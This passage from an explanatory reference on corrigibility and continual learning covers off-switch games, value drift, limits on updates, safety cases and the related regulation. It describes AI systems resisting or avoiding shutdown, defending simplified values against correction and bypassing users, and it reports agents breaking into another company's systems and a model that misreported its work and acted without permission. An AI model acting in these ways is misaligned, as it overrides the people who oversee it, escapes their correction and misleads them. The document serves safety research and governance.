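Neth also doubts that real systems would follow the theory closely enough for its guarantees to apply. For instance, an agent that gives special weight to the worst case can prefer not to receive information that might mislead it. Nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. This limits how far both the pessimistic and the reassuring theorems apply to real systems.

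Uncertainty also doesn't help if the robot is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. Because of a programming error, the robot has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54. An order to shut down may tell the robot which of these values is correct, but both are higher than 1, so it has no reason to obey.

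Carey supposes that 10% of robots have this fault. The action is harmful half the time, so there is a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so using the robot would lose on average. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order makes it worth using. The human tells it to choose the safe alternative and orders a shutdown if it disobeys, which gives an average gain of 0.9.

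Even this fails if a faulty robot can avoid the place where the order would reach it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward also leads working robots to shut themselves down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to lose, the robot will still avoid the button for even a tiny benefit, such as reusing the button's parts. He therefore wants shutdown to depend on as little as possible, such as one small component that engineers have checked, so that it still works if the rest of the robot's model is wrong.

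Even a robot with the right goal may not defer to a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting a user's files. The code is compatible with only one version of her operating system, either the old or the new. Only the assistant knows which version that is, and only the user knows which version she has. The four combinations are equally likely.

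| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only if she has the new version, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant bypasses her because its private information makes this plan better for both of them. Giving the user more information can make an assistant ask less often.

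The game shows that an AI could have the right goal, trust its user's judgment and still not leave every decision to her. It doesn't show how often a real assistant would do this, because the game lasts for only one decision and asking carries no penalty. An assessor who wants an AI to ask before every irreversible action should make that a separate requirement.

More general results suggest that designers can't get full corrigibility just by choosing the right reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that no single reward function can make an agent that simply maximises it meet all five criteria in a standard definition of corrigibility across a class of situations, including ones where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. *The shutdown problem* (2024) reports that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often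 try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. These results don't rule out corrigible agents built in other ways.

### Values that change through reflection

An agent might also change its values just by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it value systematization when an agent comes to see its previous values as examples of simpler, broader ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses his main example, a utilitarian who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Ngo compares this to the theory of relativity, which is simple and gives clear answers where earlier theories didn't.

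Suppose the care-home model values its residents' safety, company, comfort and wishes. After planning thousands of days, it concludes that these are all ways of reducing distress. Most of its plans stay the same. But it used to arrange for one resident to visit her husband's grave every Sunday because she wanted to go, and it now keeps her at home because she cries there. An extreme version of this idea, in which only suffering matters, could favour killing everyone to end their suffering.

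Conflicts between values can prompt this kind of reflection, as can situations where people have no settled preferences. A new theory about the world could too. For example, an AI that values the welfare of conscious beings might become convinced that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. It could keep valuing welfare, transfer its concern to something else, or decide that nothing matters.

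Researchers disagree about how likely an AI is to question its most basic goals. It could become very good at working out how to achieve a goal without ever asking whether the goal is worthwhile. But a good planner has to ask whether each intermediate step is worth taking, and it might apply the same habit to the goal itself.

An agent that protects its values might still simplify them, because it could regard the simpler value as a clearer statement of what it had wanted all along. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals as well as protect them. An agent might therefore simplify its values and then defend the simplified version against correction, including by people who still hold the values it started with.

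This is more serious when the model saves its conclusions, because a later session can start from the rule about distress without repeating the reasoning behind it. The model may then treat the rule as settled and use it to judge the resident's wishes, which were among the reasons for the rule. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this if the model has a memory.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

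Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems during the current period of AI development, and generally to put this above its broader ethical judgment. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction through deception or sabotage.

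The constitution also encourages Claude to reflect on its values. In the passages quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Anthropic hopes Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium, in which it genuinely endorses its core values after careful thought. Anthropic writes that if Claude comes to disagree with something after such reflection, "we want to know about it". It hopes this process will eventually produce values that Claude feels are its own. The article takes this to mean that Anthropic expects values to be more robust after a model has reflected on them.

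A constitution describes what a developer is aiming for, but training may not achieve it. Researchers have already observed language models behaving in ways that would prevent their values from being retrained. So besides knowing what the developer has asked a model to do, an assessor needs evidence of what the model does when it could avoid correction.

Anthropic's two aims could also conflict. If Claude regards its values as its own, it has the same reason to protect them as the man working for disarmament, unless accepting correction is one of those values. If Claude decided after careful reflection that it should no longer accept correction, Anthropic would want it to say so and let people retrain it anyway. Claude would then have to act on a value it had just rejected.

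## Choose how much may change, and who reviews it

Nobody can yet be sure that an advanced AI will accept correction when it disagrees, but its developer still has to decide before release how much of the AI may change afterwards and who must approve each change. The table sets out four arrangements between the extremes of freezing everything and letting reward change everything.

| Arrangement | What people or reward can correct | What can go wrong | Who approves a change | How failure shows |
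|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully frozen | Nothing, except by withdrawing the system | The world changes and the values no longer fit it | Nobody, because nothing changes | Every copy repeats the same mistake |
| Gated retraining | Any mistake that someone notices and can test for | Anything the tests miss | The developer, before each release | Behaviour jumps between versions |
| Frozen weights with readable memory | Habits and preferences held in notes | Misleading notes change behaviour | Often nobody, though someone can delete notes later | The fault disappears when someone clears the memory |
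| Bounded weight updates | Mistakes close to the tested behaviour | Anything within the limit, including rare but serious faults | Whoever sets the limit, in advance | Slow drift up to the limit, while large mistakes remain |
| Updates only in chosen situations | Mistakes that come up in those situations | Values that meet bad rewards there | Whoever chooses the situations | Old mistakes survive everywhere else |
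| Unrestricted continual reward | Any mistake that the reward penalises | Any value that the reward doesn't protect | Nobody, though whoever supplies the reward has most influence | Reward rises while independent tests get worse |

"Fully frozen" here means that the system also starts every session with an empty memory and that its developer has no plan to replace it. Most public chatbots combine gated retraining with some form of memory.

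The weakness of readable memory is that a note usually takes effect as soon as the system saves it, before anyone has approved it. The care homes could let their model record a resident's favourite breakfast without approval but require a manager to approve any note that restricts what the resident may do. Managers would then have far fewer notes to read than if they had to approve every one.

A model can also learn from reward through changes to readable text. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe prompt optimization, in which a second model looks at the first model's answers and the reward for each, then rewrites the first model's standing instructions to increase the reward. If the care-home model were learning to please managers by keeping people indoors, a reviewer might find a new line in its instructions recommending this, and could delete it. The method doesn't yet perform as well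 as reinforcement learning on the weights, and one set of instructions may not have room for everything useful.

### Keeping a model close to the version that passed

Developers can discourage a model from moving far by adding a penalty to its training. In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues give a general formula for teaching new preferences while keeping old ones. Without an optional term for stored examples, it is

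L = L_new + λ · R(π_new, π_old)

The model is trained to make L as small as possible. L_new measures how badly the model fits the new preferences. π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions give to each possible answer, and R grows as these probabilities differ more. The number λ sets how much R counts towards L.

A common choice for R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up π_new · ln(π_new / π_old) over all possible answers. Suppose managers sometimes ask the care-home model to help hide a resident's fall from her family. The tested version refuses 99% of the time, but feedback now gives helping one more point of reward than refusing. If training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of helping are the old odds multiplied by e^(1/λ). The model then helps 2.7% of the time with λ at 1, 36% of the time with λ at 0.25, and nearly always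 with λ at 0.1. Because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, a developer who wants to guarantee a bounded update also has to reject any version that has moved further than a fixed distance.

The developer must measure that distance from the version that testers examined. If each monthly update is measured from the previous month's model instead, acceptable changes can add up to a large one, as they did with Gandhi's pills. Even under the strong penalty, with λ at 1, the chance of helping would rise from 1% to 2.7% after one update, 7% after two, and 60% after five.

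Average distance can also be misleading. Suppose the tested model began half its conversations with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and the updated one says "Hello" 90% of the time. That is a divergence of 0.37 in every conversation. Suppose the updated model also agrees to hide half of all falls, and those requests come up once in a thousand conversations. The divergence on those requests is 1.61, but they add only 0.0016 to the average. A limit of 0.1 on the average would reject the new greeting but allow the cover-ups if they were the only change. Developers therefore need separate limits for the requests that matter most, and they have to think of those requests in advance.

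Penalising movement away from the earlier model also preserves that model's mistakes. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, the method that used such a penalty did not change the model's support for immigration, although the new examples favoured immigration. A developer who wants to correct the care-home model's excessive caution would have to loosen the limit for that correction.

### Separating what stays fixed from what learns

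Ideally, a developer would freeze a model's good values and let the rest of it learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that current models don't separate the weights that make them refuse harmful requests from the weights behind their other abilities. It suggests building systems with a stable part for safety and a separate part that learns from use. Chen and colleagues consider a similar design promising. It would put safety constraints in frozen layers and helpfulness preferences in small add-on modules, but they found no existing method that does this.

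Even a well-separated safety part would depend on information from the learning part. Suppose the frozen part of a care-home system forbids locking residents in. If the learning part comes to describe a locked ward as "a secure environment", the frozen part will no longer apply the rule to locked wards, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

The Oxford group also suggests looking inside the model after each update. Testers now check whether a model refuses harmful requests. They could instead check whether the internal features that produce those refusals are still there. If researchers had identified these features, a program could check all of them after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and nobody has mature tools for tracking a feature through a long period of learning.

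*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses a more direct approach for brain-like AI. Developers would find the system's concept of "human flourishing", turn it into a very strong desire, and alter the learning rule so that this desire could never fade and no other could become as strong. The system's other desires could keep changing. Steven Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it. The system would still have to work out what counts as flourishing in unfamiliar cases.

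Byrnes doesn't trust stopping training once, at the right time, to solve the problem, and he thinks other standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, wouldn't solve it either. He thinks blocking certain updates in certain situations is more promising, and people may do this by learning about others only when those others are present. A care-home system, for example, might learn only from conversations that a trained reviewer had checked. An angry relative's late-night complaint then couldn't change the system's values by itself, but a fault in the night-time plans would persist if reviewers worked only during the day.

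### Six sets of preferences in a row

Some of these methods have worked on a small scale. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 7 billion weights on six collections of preferences, one after another. The collections covered following instructions, answering as people do, helpfulness, truthfulness and, in two of them, avoiding harm. After the last one, they measured how well the model had kept the earlier preferences by comparing its score just after training on each collection with its score at the end. For example, a harmlessness score that went from 60 to 45 would be a change of −15.

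The table gives the average change on the earlier collections and the average final score on all six. Both combine ratings by another language model with two measures of word overlap.

| Method | Change on earlier preferences | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one collection after another | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| O-LoRA, which gives each collection its own directions of change | −10.46 | 23.50 |
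| EWC, which penalises changes to important weights | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| Replaying some earlier examples | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| L2P, which isolates what it learns in separate prompts | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| Training on all six at once | – | 38.00 |

L2P kept the earlier preferences best but had the lowest final score. Retention alone is a poor measure of success because a model can score well on it by learning almost nothing.

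LifeAlign also keeps a fifth of each collection of examples to replay in later rounds. It gives less weight to examples the model already handles well. If σ is the model's confidence in the preferred answer, the example's weight is (1 − σ)², so an example with σ at 0.2 counts 64 times as much as one with σ at 0.9. After each round, LifeAlign compares the change in the model's weights with the changes from earlier rounds and halves the part that points in the same directions. For example, if earlier changes all lay along the first of two axes, a new change of (4, 3) would become (2, 3).

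Li and colleagues treat the overlapping part as a conflict with what the model already knows. But if that knowledge is wrong, the overlapping part may contain most of the correction, which LifeAlign might then weaken. None of the six collections tested this. The experiment shows that a model can keep old preferences while learning new ones, but not that it can identify which ones are worth keeping. The team hasn't tried the method in a live product.

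Another comparison shows how much such results depend on the task. Chen and colleagues tested seven methods on a variety of language tasks, using T5-Large, a small language model. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a model's best score on each earlier task to its final score. O-LoRA led to the least forgetting, with a drop of 9 points compared with 40 for plain training. But it barely helped when Li and colleagues taught their model preferences. Changing only the order of the tasks moved plain training's average score from 34 to 56. A developer should therefore test a method on the values it has to protect, with the training tasks in several orders.

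The replay row shows that replaying old examples cut the loss by two thirds. This is the closest thing here to evidence for repeating a little character training before each new version. The result is encouraging, but six rounds of training on fixed collections are a much easier test than years of feedback from customers.

### Keeping a log and deciding when to test again

If a system learns after release, an investigator needs to know what it learned and when. The Oxford group proposes detailed logs of updates, limits on drift that automatically trigger new tests when exceeded, and continuous access for regulators. It also wants evaluators to state how long the results of each evaluation should hold. The group says none of these proposals is fully developed.

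A useful log for the care-home model would record which conversations led to each update, what reward they produced, how the test scores changed and who approved the release. It should also record what the model later influenced. If an overprotective version graded the answers used to train its successor, restoring an older version of the first model would not undo the overprotective version's effect on the successor.

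A trigger works only if the test behind it is large enough. Suppose the tested model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and an update lowers this to 97%. A developer who tries 100 requests, and orders a full evaluation after four or more failures, will have a false alarm about 2% of the time but will detect the decline only about 35% of the time. With 1,000 requests and a threshold of 20 or more failures, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.3% and the developer will detect the decline about 98% of the time.

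Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest having a system learn in a sandbox before release, through many sessions with simulated users. Another model would study these histories and try to predict how the system will behave after further experience. If the predictions started to fail after release, a circuit breaker would pause the learning or undo it. For some systems, though, such long-range prediction may be impossible.

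### When learning does better than freezing

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a system's values are either wrong or sound, and the probability that they are wrong at release is p. Each month, reward corrects a wrong system with probability c and spoils a sound one with probability d. If x is the probability that the system is wrong this month, next month's probability is

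x(1 − c) + (1 − x)d

Over time this probability approaches d / (c + d), whatever its starting value. If the developer freezes the system at release, the probability stays at p.

If p is 0.10, ten of 100 separately trained systems start out wrong. If c is 0.20, reward corrects two of those ten in the first month. If d is 0.01, reward also spoils about one of the 90 sound systems, so the group improves overall. If d is 0.05, it spoils four or five, and the group gets worse.

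| Arrangement | Wrong after one year | Wrong after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at release | 10% | 10% |
| Continual reward, c = 0.20 and d = 0.01 | 5% | 5% |
| Continual reward, c = 0.20 and d = 0.05 | 20% | 20% |
| Continual reward, c = 0 and d = 0.01 | 20% | 51% |

The better choice flips between the second and third rows, although only the rate of corruption has changed. In the long run, continual reward does better than freezing if

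d < c · p / (1 − p)

With c at 0.20 and p at 0.10, the break-even rate of corruption is about 2.2% a month. If the developer did excellent work and p is only 0.02, the rate falls to 0.4%. If p is 0.30, it rises to 8.6%. Continual reward is therefore easier to justify when there is good reason to doubt a system's values, provided the reward can still correct them.

In the last row, c is zero because a system with wrong values may protect them from change. Every system whose values become corrupted then stays that way, and even a low rate of corruption eventually affects nearly all systems. Freezing therefore does better for any d above zero.

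### Adding a gate

Gated retraining is continual reward run more slowly, with a filter. Suppose the developer releases one batch of changes every three months, and each batch has the same chances of correcting or spoiling a system as one month of continual reward. If everything passes the gate and d is 0.05, 17% of systems are wrong after a year, compared with 20% under continual reward, but the figure still approaches 20% over time. The slower pace does give people more time to notice a problem.

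The filter can change that. If the gate lets through a fraction a of the corrections and a fraction b of the harmful changes, the long-run share of wrong systems is

bd / (ac + bd)

With d still at 0.05, a gate that passes 90% of corrections and 20% of harmful changes lowers the share from 20% to about 5%. A gate that stops half of both leaves it at 20%, because the gate affects the long-run share only through the ratio of its two pass rates. If the evaluators make the same mistake as the system, they may pass 10% of corrections and 90% of harmful changes. The share then approaches 69%, compared with 20% without a gate.

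A gate also helps when wrong values block correction, but it only slows the rise in the share of systems that are wrong. That share still grows with every batch. With c at zero, d at 0.01 and the same good filter, it reaches about 13% after five years, compared with 51% under continual reward.

### What the numbers leave out

The model counts every wrong value equally, so a system that is too cautious about wine is scored as badly as one that would disable its off switch. It also leaves out how much harm a system does before someone corrects it. An average over many systems is a poor guide if one of the mistakes could be irreversible.

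It also leaves out changes in the world, which a fair comparison needs to include. If changing circumstances made 1% of sound frozen systems unsuitable each month, the figures for freezing would match the last row of the table, reaching 20% after a year and 51% after five.

Copies that share weights also fail together. If a company runs a million copies of one model, a 10% chance of wrong values means a 10% chance that all million have them.

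Nobody knows c and d for a real system, and both could change as it becomes more capable. A developer could estimate them in a sandbox by planting known mistakes in some copies of the system, leaving others alone, and counting how many copies in each group the reward changes. But people can plant only mistakes they recognise, and those are probably the easiest to correct, so the estimate of c would be too high for a mistake that everyone shares.

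### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Regulators of medical devices have already had to decide how much a learning product may change. A program that looks for tumours in scans can improve as its manufacturer collects more scans, but filing a full new application for every improvement would be slow. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device.

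Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, final since December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the manufacturer should use such a plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, and some of them can be automatic, but the device must keep its intended use. A plan might allow a tumour detector to learn from a new type of scanner as long as it still finds a stated percentage of tumours, but the manufacturer would have to apply again if it wanted the device to diagnose heart disease.

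In the first table's terms, this is gated retraining within limits that an outside body has approved. It suits tumour detection because a biopsy can show whether the program was right. A plan for the care-home model could limit how often the model's advice changed, but no laboratory test could show whether the new advice gave a resident the right amount of freedom.

### The European rule on systems that keep learning

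The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from.

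The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Even then, providers will carry out many of the assessments themselves, so a company that wants its system to keep learning will often decide whether its own planned changes are acceptable. The Act also doesn't specify how far a system's values may move. Providers have to set a limit they can measure, which brings back the difficulty with average distance.

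### Safety cases before training continues

These rules mainly concern products that people can buy or use, but an AI trained on reward can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that this monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

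On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

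*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the care-home model, the objective might be that no more than one plan in 10,000 confines a resident against her will. The evidence could be test results and a review of real plans, and the argument would be the reasoning from that evidence to the conclusion that the model meets the objective. The scope would name the version, its memory settings and the kind of home. If the model learned from use, it could leave that scope even in the same setting, so the case would also have to cover the versions it might become.

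OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Under its proposal, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), each case's reviewers would include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace everything they had used a misaligned model for, including generating data and scoring other models.

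By November, OpenAI had begun to put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, which are research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It says the company has introduced safety cases and now believes frontier training should happen without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

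Two episodes from 2026 show what such gates can and can't catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI found the problem through a limited release to employees, which served as an extra test. It paused their access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

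In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further. Testing before release worked in this case, at least for the faults that OpenAI's tests could detect.

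thezvi welcomes the proposal for safety cases but doubts that carrying out every item would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He would count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. He would also give vetoes to board members and technical staff, so that the decision didn't rest with one level of management. That would add more chances to stop a dangerous run, but it would still leave the decision with OpenAI.
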